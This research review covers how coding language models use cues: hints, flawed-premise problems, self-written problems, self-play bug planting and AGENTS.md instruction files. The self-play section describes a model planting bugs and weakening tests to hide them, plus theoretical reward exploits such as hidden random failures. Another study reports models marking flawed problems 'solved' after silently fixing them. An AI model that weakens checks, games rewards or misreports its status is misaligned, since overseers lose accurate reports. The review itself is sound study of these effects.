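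Rewording may not be the cause of that gap. A model that answers each question correctly 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four in a row right only 89% of the time. The questions in a family can also differ in their objects or layout as well as their wording, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. To isolate the effect of wording, researchers would have to compare four tries at one question with one try at each of four paraphrases.

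Kelly and colleagues chose their starting questions from ones that at least one leading model had answered incorrectly, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. The models answered in a single turn without tools, so their errors are weak evidence of how often a coding agent would fail on a reworded request.

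## Knowledge a model applies only when asked

A language model can make a mistake in a program and still explain that mistake correctly when asked about it. In such cases, the model already has the knowledge it needs but does not use it, unlike an agent that has to guess at a requirement only the user knows.

Suppose the task is to delete every negative number from a Python list, and a model writes this:

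```python
def drop_negatives(numbers):
    for n in numbers:
        if n < 0:
            numbers.remove(n)
```

For the list 3, −1, −2, 5, the function leaves 3, −2, 5. When the loop deletes −1, the numbers after it move forward one place, so the loop skips −2. This is a common mistake in Python, and a model that makes it may well be able to describe it.

### Solve, ask, then hint

A researcher can find out in three steps:

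1. Give the model the task with no help and record the failure.
2. In a fresh session, a new conversation that contains nothing from earlier ones, ask what happens when a Python loop deletes items from the list it is going through.
3. In another fresh session, give the task again with a hint that names the step, such as "take care when deleting items inside a loop".

The sessions have to be separate because the model's own answer about deleting items would give it the hint, and with its first program in the context it might only patch that program.

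| Answers the question | Solves the task with the hint | Most likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | The model had the knowledge but did not apply it |
| Yes | No | Something else in the task is also too hard |
| No | Yes | The hint supplied knowledge the model lacked |
| No | No | The model lacks the knowledge |

The researcher should also rerun the plain task without the hint to allow for luck. Adding the hint to tasks the model had already solved is also useful, because it might make the model fail some of them.

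### How much a hint gives away

Hints for the list problem could range from "check your code before you answer" to "loop over a copy of the list". The second hint is the solution, so a model with no knowledge of the trap could follow it, and a success would show only that the model can write such a loop. The first hint contains no facts about lists, so if it leads to a correct program, the model must have found both the fault and the repair using its existing knowledge. "Take care when deleting items inside a loop" lies in between, since it points to the fault but doesn't include the repair.

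Puzzles in which symbols stand for digits are an extreme example. The solver has to use a few sums to work out which digit each symbol stands for, then calculate a new sum. In *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought*, Patel (2026) found that a 30-billion-parameter model solved 3% of these puzzles, but 57% of the same puzzles when the prompt revealed what every symbol meant. Revealing half of the symbols barely helped. The model could evidently do much of the arithmetic once it knew the symbols, but this doesn't show that it could have done the hard part, which was working out the symbols.

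Even a general instruction to look for mistakes suggests that there are some, and a model might start reporting mistakes that don't exist. But someone can add this instruction without already knowing about the trap, which isn't possible with a hint that names it.

### Tasks with a flaw in them

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Critical Thinking in LLM Code Generation*, measured the effect of a general instruction on programming tasks. They took 600 problems from HumanEval and MBPP+ and made three flawed versions of each. The first contained a comment or hint that contradicted the code. The second lacked one randomly chosen type of information, such as the variable names or the constants. The third lacked a premise that the researchers' formula rated important.

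Fifteen models attempted the 1,800 flawed problems, both as they stood and with an instruction to check the premises for errors first. On average, the models reported the flaw in 28% of cases without the instruction and 65% with it. All of them improved, but by very different amounts:

| Model | Flaws reported unprompted | Flaws reported when told to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 81% |
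| o4-mini | 12% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3 70B | 16% | 46% |

The instruction did not say what was wrong, so models could often detect flaws they had not mentioned. However, the experiment never paired the instruction with a problem that had no flaw, so a model that claimed to find an error whenever it was told to look would have scored well. The unprompted figures may also be too low, because a model that silently worked out a missing variable name and wrote correct code would count as having missed the flaw.

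Yang and Wang avoided both difficulties in *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem* (October 2026), a study of 14 models. Its 30 problems come from mechanics rather than programming, and the models had to solve them without tools. Each problem has a valid version and a flawed one that differs in a single fact. In one pair, a loaded beam rests on a bed that can push it up but not hold it down, and the load makes the left end rise by 3.49 mm. In the valid version, a gauge reading agrees with this rise. In the flawed version, the gauge shows the same end 2.84 mm lower, which is impossible.

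The study used three kinds of prompt. The solve prompt presents the problem without mentioning flaws, and the reply must end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve". The premise-check prompt tells the model to look for missing, contradictory or impossible data, and replaces "cannot solve" with "flawed". The critique prompt presents a worked solution in which one step may be wrong, so it tests whether a model can check someone else's reasoning and is not directly comparable with the other two.

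With the solve prompt, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Astra and GPT-5.6-Sol rejected all 30 flawed problems. Skill at mechanics did not fully explain the differences between models. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19 of 25 valid problems of the same types, and GPT-5.5 solved 16. But Opus 4.8 rejected only 7 of the flawed problems, while GPT-5.5 rejected 28.

Yang and Wang tried the premise-check prompt on nine of the pairs. Every model that had missed a flaw in those pairs now rejected more flawed problems, but five models also rejected more valid ones. To find out which part of the prompt mattered, they tested the instruction and the new status option separately on five Anthropic models. With either one alone, the models rejected 43 of 45 flawed problems. Offering "flawed" as a possible status was apparently enough of a hint, even without an instruction to check anything.

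They then compared the solve prompt with the new status option on all 30 pairs, running both over the same period. With this option, the model was also asked for the type of flaw and a reason.

| Model | Flawed problems rejected: solve prompt | Flawed problems rejected: "flawed" option | Valid problems solved: solve prompt | Valid problems solved: "flawed" option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
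| Claude Opus 5 | 12 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 24 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

The gain for Opus 5 is probably exaggerated. It rejected only 12 of the flawed problems with the solve prompt, compared with 23, 26 and 29 in three earlier runs with the same prompt, and Yang and Wang could not explain the drop. Three of the four models solved fewer valid problems with the new option, and for Sonnet 5.5 this cancelled out the benefit.

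A model can notice a flaw in a problem and still fail to reject it. In the first round of tests, Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 failed to reject 12 flawed problems between them. All 12 replies described the flaw, but 11 went on to solve a corrected version of the problem and report it as "solved". Software that read only the status would miss the warning in the reply. In 14 of its 30 replies, by contrast, Sonnet 5 made a check that could have exposed the flaw but drew the wrong conclusion from it. AI raters sorted the replies into these categories and no human expert confirmed their labels, although the researchers checked the numbers in the corrected solutions.

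### Plans and bug reports in programming contests

In a programming contest, the hard part is often finding an algorithm that is fast enough. *ELABORATION* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied how much feedback helps a model solve contest problems, using 8,320 of them. The model worked through each problem in four stages (understanding, planning, coding and debugging), with feedback at each stage. OpenAI's o1-mini played the person giving the feedback. As a "student" it relied on its own knowledge, and as a "teacher" it was also given reference solutions and notes on the required algorithms.

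On problems published after the models' training data ended, the average pass@1 was 23.3% without feedback, 26.4% with the student's feedback and 32.6% with the teacher's. The teacher could pass on parts of a correct solution, so the larger gain from its feedback is weak evidence that the models already knew what to do. Even the student may have supplied new knowledge, since o1-mini alone solved 59.3% of these problems, while GPT-4o solved 38.7% alone and 42.0% with the student's help.

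Feedback helped most with writing the code and least with understanding the problem. The models summarized the requirements correctly at least 90% of the time, even on hard problems. They chose the right algorithm for 72% of easy problems but only 41% of hard ones.

Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues (2026), in *Idea First, Code Later*, separated knowing the algorithm from writing the code. They gave 19 models 83 contest problems in three ways: with no plan, with a plan the model had just written, and with a plan by someone who had set or tested the problem. The table shows pass@1 for some of the models.

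| Model | No plan | Its own plan | Expert's plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 68.7% | 83.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.4% | 45.8% | 72.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 41.0% | 31.3% | 59.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28.9% | 45.8% | 43.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 19.3% | 48.2% |
| Average of all 19 | 23.2% | 23.1% | 37.7% |

An expert's plan contains the algorithm, so the gain of 14.5 points shows how often the models could write the code once they had the idea. A model's own plan adds no outside information, but writing one first might have helped if the models had known the right algorithms and merely failed to think of them. On average, it did not help. DeepSeek-R1 was the main exception, gaining 17 points. It may have had knowledge that it did not use when it went straight to the code, or it may have benefited from a second round of reasoning. Each model attempted each problem only once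 per condition.

Pointing out a bug is a narrower hint, because the program already exists. Yang and colleagues asked five graduate students to help GPT-4 Turbo debug its solutions to 300 problems. The students could describe errors but not edit the code. Automatic feedback from o1-mini and the compiler had already raised the share of problems solved from 33% to 38%, and the students raised it to 62%. GPT-4 Turbo fixed 75% of the bugs that the automatic feedback identified correctly and 87% of those that the students identified correctly. The main obstacle was finding the bugs, since only 23% of the errors the automatic feedback identified were real, compared with 81% of those the students identified. Some of the improvement may come from extra attempts, because the exchange could last ten rounds.

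A failing test reveals less than a description of the bug, because it shows that the program is wrong for a particular input but not why. *DePro* (2026) nevertheless found that giving a model failing tests helped it debug contest programs significantly more than asking it to try again with no new information.

### A procedure the model never begins

In one case from Patel's experiments, a model had learned a procedure but never started it. The model was Nemotron-3-Nano, which has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3.5 billion at a time. Patel trained an add-on, less than 3% of the model's size, on written-out solutions to logic puzzles and short calculations. The tasks did not involve programming.

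Some of these solutions opened with a word such as "Bit" or "Group", whereas the original model usually began its reasoning with "I". When Patel gave the trained model the correct text up to each point, it followed the procedure with 92% to 95% accuracy. When the model wrote its own answer, it opened with its usual "I" and began the procedure it had learned 0% of the time.

Giving the model only the first word might therefore have been enough to start the procedure, but not necessarily to finish it. The 92% to 95% figure comes from a test in which every earlier step was already correct, so the model never had to recover from its own errors. On the puzzles with symbols for digits, the written solutions happened to open in the model's usual way, and the model began them but departed from them partway through. Patel recommends writing training examples in the style a model already uses. The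 failure came from training a small model on an unfamiliar style, so it is weak evidence of how often a leading coding model fails to begin a method it knows.

### Hints that do harm

A hint can also lead a model to choose a method that it then gets wrong. In *The Invisible Lottery*, Narula, Rafique and Bindschaedler (2026) gave models tasks with several correct solutions and changed details of the prompt that were not part of the task. One task was to calculate Fibonacci numbers, each the sum of the previous two. A simple loop is enough, but matrix exponentiation needs fewer steps for large inputs.

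When the prompt told GPT-5 that it was a computer science professor who prefers algorithms with proven bounds, it tried matrix exponentiation in four of five runs, and all five runs failed the tests. When the prompt asked for matrix exponentiation by name, GPT-5 used it in all five runs and passed every time, so the earlier failures did not come from a lack of knowledge. Narula and colleagues do not establish the cause. Claude Sonnet 4 used the same algorithm successfully under the professor prompt. The GPT-5 result is a striking case from a study that covered 1,135 combinations of task and cue. Across three tasks and three models, however, all 120 runs that named an algorithm passed, so naming the method seems safer than hinting at it through a role.

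General advice on how to think can also hurt performance. In *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* (2026), an instruction to reason step by step lowered GPT-4o's success rate on 315 contest problems from 46.0% to 36.8%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 hardly changed, from 62.2% to 63.5%. Having to write its own plan first lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score by almost 10 points, and Hadhoud and colleagues suggest that a model can become locked into a flawed plan. An expert judged 22 of the plans that GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 wrote. Twelve of the 15 correct plans led to a working program, and none of the 7 incorrect ones did.

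In *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of advice about efficiency. They asked three models to write programs for 100 scheduling, packing and similar problems, and ran each program on many inputs, 4,577 in all. One prompt asked only for a correct program, while the other also asked for efficiency and suggested standard techniques, such as setting tighter limits on the possible answers. In one version of the experiment, the programs used OR-Tools, a library that searches for a solution once the program states the rules.

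With OR-Tools in Python, the advice lowered the share of inputs that DeepSeek-V3.2's programs solved correctly from 43.9% to 36.5%. For GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share changed by at most 3.6 points with any programming method. The advice also didn't make programs much faster. In Python, with or without OR-Tools, programs written with the advice took longer on 40% to 63% of the inputs that both versions solved.

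Wang and colleagues compared the programs and found six recurring faults. In one, the model sets a limit without proving that it is valid. If a program caps a schedule at 20 days when the shortest possible one takes 22, it rules out every correct answer before the search begins. DeepSeek-V3.2 added unproved limits to 19 of its programs, and accuracy on those problems fell by an average of 6.7 points. GPT-5.3-Codex did so in 11 programs, but its limits were usually valid, and accuracy rose by 2.8 points. Some plain Python programs replaced a complete search with a quicker approximation.

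The advice asked for speed as well as correctness, so the extra goal, rather than the techniques, may have caused some of the harm. Wang and colleagues recommend using the model mainly to state the rules of the problem, leaving the search to the library, and checking any shortcut the model adds before relying on it.

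## Problems the model wrote itself

Some people test for cue dependence by giving a model a problem it wrote itself. They ask the model for a hard programming problem and its solution, then paste the problem alone into a fresh session. If the model fails, it seems to have had the right ideas but could not access them without the earlier conversation.

The conversation in which a model wrote a problem may also have included an existing problem it started from, the name of an algorithm, abandoned drafts and the solution. If the new problem is well posed, these cues are redundant, because the problem alone determines the answer. But removing them can show that the model depends on cues only if it could otherwise solve the problem, and having written the problem is poor evidence that it could.

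### Building a problem backwards

An author can choose the answer first, as when someone multiplies two primes and asks for the factors. Here is a programming puzzle of the same kind:

```python
def check(n):
    return n % 7 == 3 and n % 11 == 5 and n % 13 == 6
```

The task is to find a whole number from 0 to 1,000 for which `check` returns True. In Python, `n % 7` means the remainder after dividing `n` by 7. The author can pick 500, divide it by 7, 11 and 13, and write the three remainders into the function. The solver sees only the remainders and has to find 500, the only number in the range that fits. Without tools, the solver has to try many numbers or know a method for combining remainders. With Python, a short loop finds the answer immediately, so how much harder the problem is to solve than to write depends on tools as well as skill.

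In a fresh session, the model that wrote the problem no longer has the answer, 500. Any puzzle is easier with the answer in view, so a failure here would be very little evidence that the model needs hints.

With some problems, though, the author does the solver's work too, as when someone invents a scheduling problem and then works out an algorithm for it. *AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) points out that writing a problem can demand even more than solving it. The author of a contest problem has to set limits that rule out slow programs and devise tests that catch wrong ones.

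The evidence is mixed on how closely a model's skill at writing problems is related to its skill at solving them. *League of LLMs* (2025) compared eight models on programming tasks and found no simple relationship. OpenAI's o3-mini, for example, did well on other models' questions but wrote some of the easiest. *The Token Games* (2026), in which models wrote puzzles for one another, found a strong correlation of 0.81 between success at writing puzzles and success at solving them.

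Models also seem to be bad at predicting what they will fail. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) asked models to write a multiple-choice question that they would probably get wrong, and nearly all wrote questions they could answer. One Llama model asked for the capital of France, predicted that it might choose Berlin, and then answered correctly. One possible objection is that the task is impossible, because a model that supplies the answer while writing a question should be able to give it later. No model raised this objection, and the paper considers it incorrect. It does fail for puzzles like `check`, where the puzzle's writer never has to work out the answer.

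### What AutoCode found

AutoCode uses a language model to write programming-contest problems. It picks a random problem from the contest website Codeforces, and the model adds, removes or changes some of the conditions. The model then writes two solutions to the new problem, one meant to be fast enough for a contest and a brute-force one that tries every possibility, which is slow but hard to get wrong.

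Suppose the problem is to find the largest product of two numbers in a list. A fast solution might multiply the two largest numbers, while a brute-force solution would try every pair. Running both on the list −9, −8, 1, 2 exposes the mistake in the fast solution. It gives 2, but the brute-force solution gives 72 by multiplying the two negative numbers.

AutoCode runs both programs on a large set of tests that covers small inputs thoroughly. It keeps the problem only if their outputs match on every test, except for large inputs on which the slow program runs out of time. This check removed 27% of the problems and raised the share with a correct fast solution from 86% to 94%.

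Zhou and colleagues report that about 4.2% of the problems were solvable, but not by the model that wrote them. Their appendix explains that "cannot solve" means the model's fast solution was wrong, so the model never had a correct solution to lose when the conversation ended. The 4.2% is therefore evidence that a model can write a sound problem without being able to solve it, but not evidence of the cue dependence that the fresh-session test is meant to detect.

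It may not even show that the model is consistently unable to solve such problems. On about 5% of the generated problems, pass@1 was between 0.1 and 0.5, so the model succeeded on some attempts but not others. Zhou and colleagues used o3 and GPT-5 to build tests for existing problems, but they do not say which model wrote the new ones or how many problems the 4.2% is based on.

### Malformed problems

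The published example of a problem that the model wrote but could not solve contains a mistake. Two rival restaurant chains want to open at the junctions of a road network. Restaurants at neighbouring junctions must belong to the same chain, and restaurants two steps apart must belong to different chains. The task is to open as many restaurants as possible, with at least one for each chain. The mistake is in the first sample, which gives a maximum of three restaurants for five junctions in a line.

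Four of the five junctions can be occupied. One chain can take the first two and the other chain the last two, with the middle one left empty. Occupied neighbours then belong to the same chain, and the only occupied junctions two steps apart, the second and fourth, belong to different chains. A correct program would contradict the sample answer, and it would fail the hidden tests if they contained the same mistake.

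A competitive programmer had similar trouble in 2025 when asking Claude 3.7 to write contest problems. In one problem, each depot in a row has some packages, and each truck serves a run of neighbouring depots. The task is to make the heaviest truckload as light as possible. For five depots with 2, 8, 5, 1 and 9 packages and three trucks, Claude gave the answer as 9, but the correct answer is 10.

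We can check this by setting a limit and filling each truck until the next depot would exceed it. With a limit of 9, the loads are 2, 8, 5 + 1 and 9, which takes four trucks. With a limit of 10, they are 2 + 8, 5 + 1 and 9, which takes three, so the answer is 10. Claude included this arrangement in its explanation and correctly gave the heaviest load as 10, but then presented a supposedly better one with loads of 2, 13 and 10, and gave its maximum as 9.

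The problem was good apart from its sample answer, but it was not new. Versions of it have appeared online many times, so a model might solve it from memory in a fresh session.

When the programmer asked for something harder, Claude eventually wrote a problem about a network of quantum bits. The quality of a path was the quality of its weakest connection, and the program had to find the *k*-th best path quality between two points while the network changed. Claude's solution ignored the changes, and further prompting didn't produce one that worked. The programmer couldn't solve it either and suspected that no program could within the time and memory limits.

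A fresh-session test on problems like these would produce failures unrelated to lost context. If the quantum problem has no feasible solution, every model would fail it. A correct program for the depot problem would fail a test whose expected answer is 9. Some of this risk remains even with AutoCode's check, because about 6% of the fast solutions that pass it are wrong. If those solutions supplied the expected answers, a perfect solver could appear to fail up to 6% of the problems.

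o3 is also poor at rating the quality of the problems it generated. Its ratings correlated at 0.07 with those of human experts, while the experts' ratings correlated at 0.71 with one another.

### Whether a model's own problems are harder for it

Models often do better on tests they wrote themselves. In *Silencer* (2025), seven models wrote benchmarks and took one another's. By the paper's measure of bias, models had an average advantage of 0.103 on their own tests in one task and 0.058 in another. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, found the same advantage, mainly in machine translation. When models both wrote the test material and graded the results, the effect was strong enough that each model ranked itself first.

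Xu and colleagues attribute part of a model's advantage on problems it wrote itself to style. The texts a model writes tend to resemble one another, and their style suits that model when it takes the test. The answer key may also add to the advantage, because a model that wrote the key can repeat a mistake and still be marked correct. These advantages could hide a real drop in performance in a fresh session, so researchers need problems written by another model for comparison.

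The Token Games comes closest to directly testing models on their own problems. GPT-5.5 won 97.6% of its rounds as a solver but only 38.2% as a setter. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 69.5% of its opponents' valid puzzles but won 1.8% of its rounds as a setter. Setters often lost because the opponent solved the puzzle or because they could not solve it themselves. The win rates combine these two outcomes, so they do not measure how often a model failed on its own puzzle. *MathDuels* (2026), a similar contest in mathematics, does not test this because each model attempts only the problems that other models wrote.

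### Training on planted bugs

Models can also improve by training on problems they set for themselves, a method called self-play. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a single 32-billion-parameter model both to plant bugs in real software projects and to repair them.

In its first role, the model receives a working project and finds out how to run its tests. It creates a bug by deleting code or undoing changes from the project's history, then removes or weakens the tests that would reveal the bug. Software checks that the original project passes its tests, that the bug makes some of them fail, and that every changed file contributes to the bug.

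In its second role, the model receives the broken project, without its history, and the test changes needed to restore the original checks. It gets no written description of the bug. It usually makes eight attempts at a repair, and some failed repairs become new bugs for it to fix.

The bug-planting role earns a reward that depends on *s*, the share of repair attempts that succeed. An invalid bug scores −1. A valid bug scores −0.8 if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, and 1 − 1.8*s* otherwise. With eight attempts, this gives:

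| Successful repairs | Reward for planting the bug |
| --- | --- |
| 0 of 8 | −0.8 |
| 1 of 8 | 0.775 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.1 |
| 7 of 8 | −0.575 |
| 8 of 8 | −0.8 |

The reward is highest when exactly one of the eight attempts succeeds, but aiming for very hard bugs is risky because all eight might fail. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success, the expected reward for a valid bug is 1 − 1.8*p* − 1.8(1 − *p*)⁸, where the last term is the expected reward lost to cases in which every attempt fails. The expected reward is highest when *p* is about 0.26, slightly above the value of around 0.2 that Wei and colleagues give.

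Training raised the model's resolution rate by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro. The model also did better than one trained on issues and tests prepared by people. The reward for intermediate difficulty contributed almost nothing, since the results were nearly as good when Wei and colleagues rewarded any valid bug instead. They suggest that a single success rate is too noisy to teach the model what makes a bug hard. How the model planted bugs mattered more. Without detailed guidance, it tended to make trivial one-line changes, and training on those helped least.

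To plant a bug, the model starts with working code, so the solution exists before the problem does. If it deletes a file and later fails to rewrite it, the failure may only mean that deleting code is easier than writing it. Wei and colleagues describe two theoretical ways to exploit this, neither of which the trained model used. A bug-planting model could insert a function that fails at random and scramble the rest of the code to hide it. It could also use one narrow type of problem and keep making it longer, such as multiplication with more and more digits.

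Choi, Kaya and colleagues observed a milder form of this problem in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026). They trained a model with 7 billion parameters to break and repair short programs, rewarding it for creating bugs that it repaired in some but not all of four attempts. Its bugs became harder but less realistic during training. Its success at repairing bugs from other sources rose at first and later fell, with the largest drop on bugs that people had written or edited.

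To prevent this drift, Choi and colleagues collected 900 realistic bugs, mixed them into the repair practice, and rewarded the model for planting similar ones. This raised the average repair rate by 7.0 points compared with ordinary self-play. The rate rose by 11 points on bugs in code written by language models and by 3.4 points on bugs that people had written or edited. How well a model repairs its own bugs can therefore be a poor predictor of how well it repairs other bugs.

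They also found that leading models often failed to repair programs for tasks the models could solve from scratch, and sometimes repaired programs for tasks they could not solve from scratch. A model that fails to repair a program may therefore still know how to write a correct one.

### Producing an answer and then judging it

Related research tests whether models agree with their own output when they later evaluate it. In 2023, ChatGPT answered 15 when asked for 7 + 8, but replied "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. In *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) measured how often models contradict themselves in this way.

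Li and colleagues designed the questions so that a model couldn't seem consistent by approving everything. In some tasks, they asked the model for both right and wrong answers and checked whether it could tell which was which. In others, the model had to choose between two options in random order. GPT-4 was consistent 76% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. It reached 95% on factual questions but only 62% on a task that required changing one number in a sum to reach a target. For example, changing the 4 to a 1 in 4 × 19 + 3 × 11 lowers the total from 109 to 52.

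In *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote longer texts and then answered multiple-choice questions about them, with the texts still in the input. They made frequent errors, and human readers of the same texts did better. In one example, GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends spent years sketching designs for a house, then answered that they had sketched only one. Missing context cannot explain that error. A model can evidently misread its own writing, so a failure in a fresh session may also be ordinary misreading.

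In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) extended this research to more recent models. They gave ten models 12 kinds of test covering 491 concepts, none of them from a programming benchmark. In the test closest to solving a self-generated problem, the model starts with a multiple-choice question it has answered correctly. It rewrites the question so that all the original options are wrong, adds "none of the above", and then answers the new version.

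Guessing would give the intended answer 20% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it about 77% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 45%, GPT-5.1 36% and GPT-5.2 30%. The margins of error are so wide that each figure probably comes from only about ten questions.

The test counts failures to write the intended question along with failures to solve it, so these low scores do not necessarily mean that the models failed to solve their own questions. Suppose a model has to change "What is 3 + 5?" so that all four options, 8, 9, 10 and 11, are wrong. "What is 3 + 15?" would work. But if the model wrote "What is 3 + 6?", the right answer would be 9, and the model would count as inconsistent for choosing it. Mancoridis and Hitzig checked the format of a sample of the models' outputs, but not whether the new questions had the intended answer.

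A model can be consistent and still be wrong. Mancoridis and Hitzig also tested whether models repeated medical mistakes that clinicians had identified. The more consistent models tended to repeat more of them, although within a single model, consistency on a topic did not predict mistakes on that topic. A model can make the same error when writing an answer and when checking it, so its approval of its own solution to a problem it wrote is not enough to show that the solution is correct.

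### A clean test

A better experiment would start with a model writing a set of problems, each with a fast solution and a brute-force one. The researcher would compare the two programs, as AutoCode does, and have a person or a different model solve each problem from the statement alone. This second check would catch wrong samples and missing rules. *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (2026) uses this kind of trial solve to check rewritten problems. The researcher would also remove close copies of published problems.

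The model's one correct solution may have been lucky, which informal tests usually don't check. To find out, the researcher would delete the solution from the original conversation, leave everything else in place, and have the model solve the problem again, perhaps 20 times. The model would then make 20 attempts in fresh sessions that contain only the problem and a plain instruction to solve it, with the same tools as before. The difference between the two success rates measures the effect of losing the conversation.

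To find out which part of the conversation mattered, the researcher would put one item at a time into further fresh sessions.

| Item restored | Most likely explanation if success returns |
| --- | --- |
| The general topic, such as "graphs" | The model knew a suitable method but had not thought of it |
| The name of the algorithm | The same, although the name gives away more |
| The model's own plan | The model could write the program but could not reliably find the plan again |
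| The brute-force solution | The model had misunderstood the task, or needed a program to check its work against |
| The answer itself | The model could not find the answer unaided, perhaps because it had built the problem backwards |

Restoring a flawed plan could do harm, as the contest experiments by Hadhoud and colleagues suggest, so the researcher should check the plan first.

The last part is a control with problems that another model wrote, checked in the same way and of similar difficulty. Suppose model A solves 40% of its own problems in a fresh session and 70% when the prompt names the algorithm. If the same kind of hint also raises its score on model B's problems from 40% to 70%, A needs help finding methods, but having written a problem makes no difference. If the hint adds only 10 points on B's problems, A may have kept some knowledge of its own problems that the hint brings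 back. Model B should also attempt both sets, because the hints for A's problems might reveal more of the solution. If they did, B would also gain more on that set.

No published study appears to have run this full design. AutoCode checks problems carefully but does not report giving them back, with cues restored, to the model that wrote them. Mancoridis and Hitzig have a model answer its own questions but do not verify the questions first. The problems that pass AutoCode's check would be a reasonable place to start, since the model that wrote each one also wrote a fast solution whose outputs matched those of a brute-force program.

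## Instruction files for coding assistants

According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, each Claude Code session starts without the conversation from earlier ones. A developer may therefore have to explain the same project many times, unless the explanation is in a context file, which the agent reads whenever it starts work. Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md, and most other agents read AGENTS.md.

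Developers hope that such a file will help the agent find the right code sooner, run the right commands, follow the team's conventions and solve more tasks. There is much better evidence that it helps with commands and conventions than that it helps the agent find code sooner or solve more tasks.

### What a file contains and how the model receives it

Here is a short invented example:

```markdown
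# AGENTS.md

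## Overview
`billing/` calculates invoices. `web/` contains the website.

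## Commands
- Run one test file: `make check FILE=tests/test_tax.py`
- The full test suite takes 25 minutes. Avoid it for small changes.

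## Conventions
- Store amounts of money as whole pence.
- Do not edit `generated/`. A weekly script overwrites it.
```

The overview is a redundant cue, because the agent can list the folders and read the code. The agent could also discover that the tests are slow, but only by waiting for them to finish. The line about `generated/` is an informative cue if nothing else in the project mentions the script. The rule about money is redundant as long as the existing code follows it, but becomes misleading if the team changes the code without updating the file.

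Developers can write instruction files themselves or have the agent draft them, usually with the `/init` command. For *Guardrails Beat Guidance* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues collected 679 of these files from GitHub and sorted their 25,532 rules. About 65% were specific to the project, such as where to find a password. The rest were more general, such as advice to think step by step.

The agent's software adds the file to the model's input before the task. According to *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026), Claude Code puts the file in a message straight after its system prompt (the standing instructions from the agent's maker), with a note that the model must follow it exactly. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, uses a similar message without the emphasis. The software adds the project's code later, only when the agent opens a file. *Harness Engineering*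 (2026), which examined the source code of eleven agents, reports that Mistral Vibe and OpenCode also delay some instructions, loading a subfolder's AGENTS.md only when the agent reads something in that subfolder.

### Success rates with and without a file

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether context files help agents solve more tasks. The researchers, from ETH Zurich and the company LogicStar, used 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench. None of the projects in SWE-bench Lite came with a context file, so they also built CTXBench, a set of 138 tasks from 12 less popular Python projects whose developers had written context files.

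Four agents attempted each task once without an instruction file and once with a file that the agent's own model had generated. On CTXBench, they also attempted each task with the developers' file.

| Agent and model | SWE-bench Lite, no file | SWE-bench Lite, model's file | CTXBench, no file | CTXBench, model's file | CTXBench, developers' file |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 59.9% | 58.7% | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
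| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 56.6% | 54.4% | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 47.7% | 47.6% | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 31.1% | 32.4% | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |
| Average | 48.8% | 48.3% | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |

Model-written files lowered the average success rate by 0.5 points on SWE-bench Lite and by about 2 points on CTXBench. Developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. None of these changes was statistically significant. The developers' files did significantly better than the model-written ones (p = 0.038), but nearly half of that gap is due to the model-written files doing worse than no file at all.

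The effect on cost was clearer. Model-written files raised the average cost of a task by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on CTXBench, and developers' files raised it by about 19%. Agents given a file ran more tests, and they searched and read more of the project.

The agents acted on the files' contents. They used `uv`, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and less than once per hundred tasks when it did not.

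### Why the files added so little

Most of the context files contained a project overview, which should have helped agents find the relevant code. Gloaguen and colleagues counted the steps an agent took before it first opened or edited a file that the human fix had changed. Context files did not meaningfully reduce this number for any agent. GPT-5.1 mini took more steps with them, partly because it searched for the context file and read it again even though the text was already in its input.

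The overviews may simply have repeated what the project's documentation already explained. When the researchers deleted the documentation and example code, model-written files raised success by an average of 2.7 points across the three agents tested, and did better than the developers' files. An overview may therefore be useful in a project without other documentation. Overviews may also help in projects that have documentation. Removing them from the model-written files lowered GPT-5.2's success rate on CTXBench from 68.1% to 62.3%, although the drop was not statistically significant and there was almost no drop on SWE-bench Lite.

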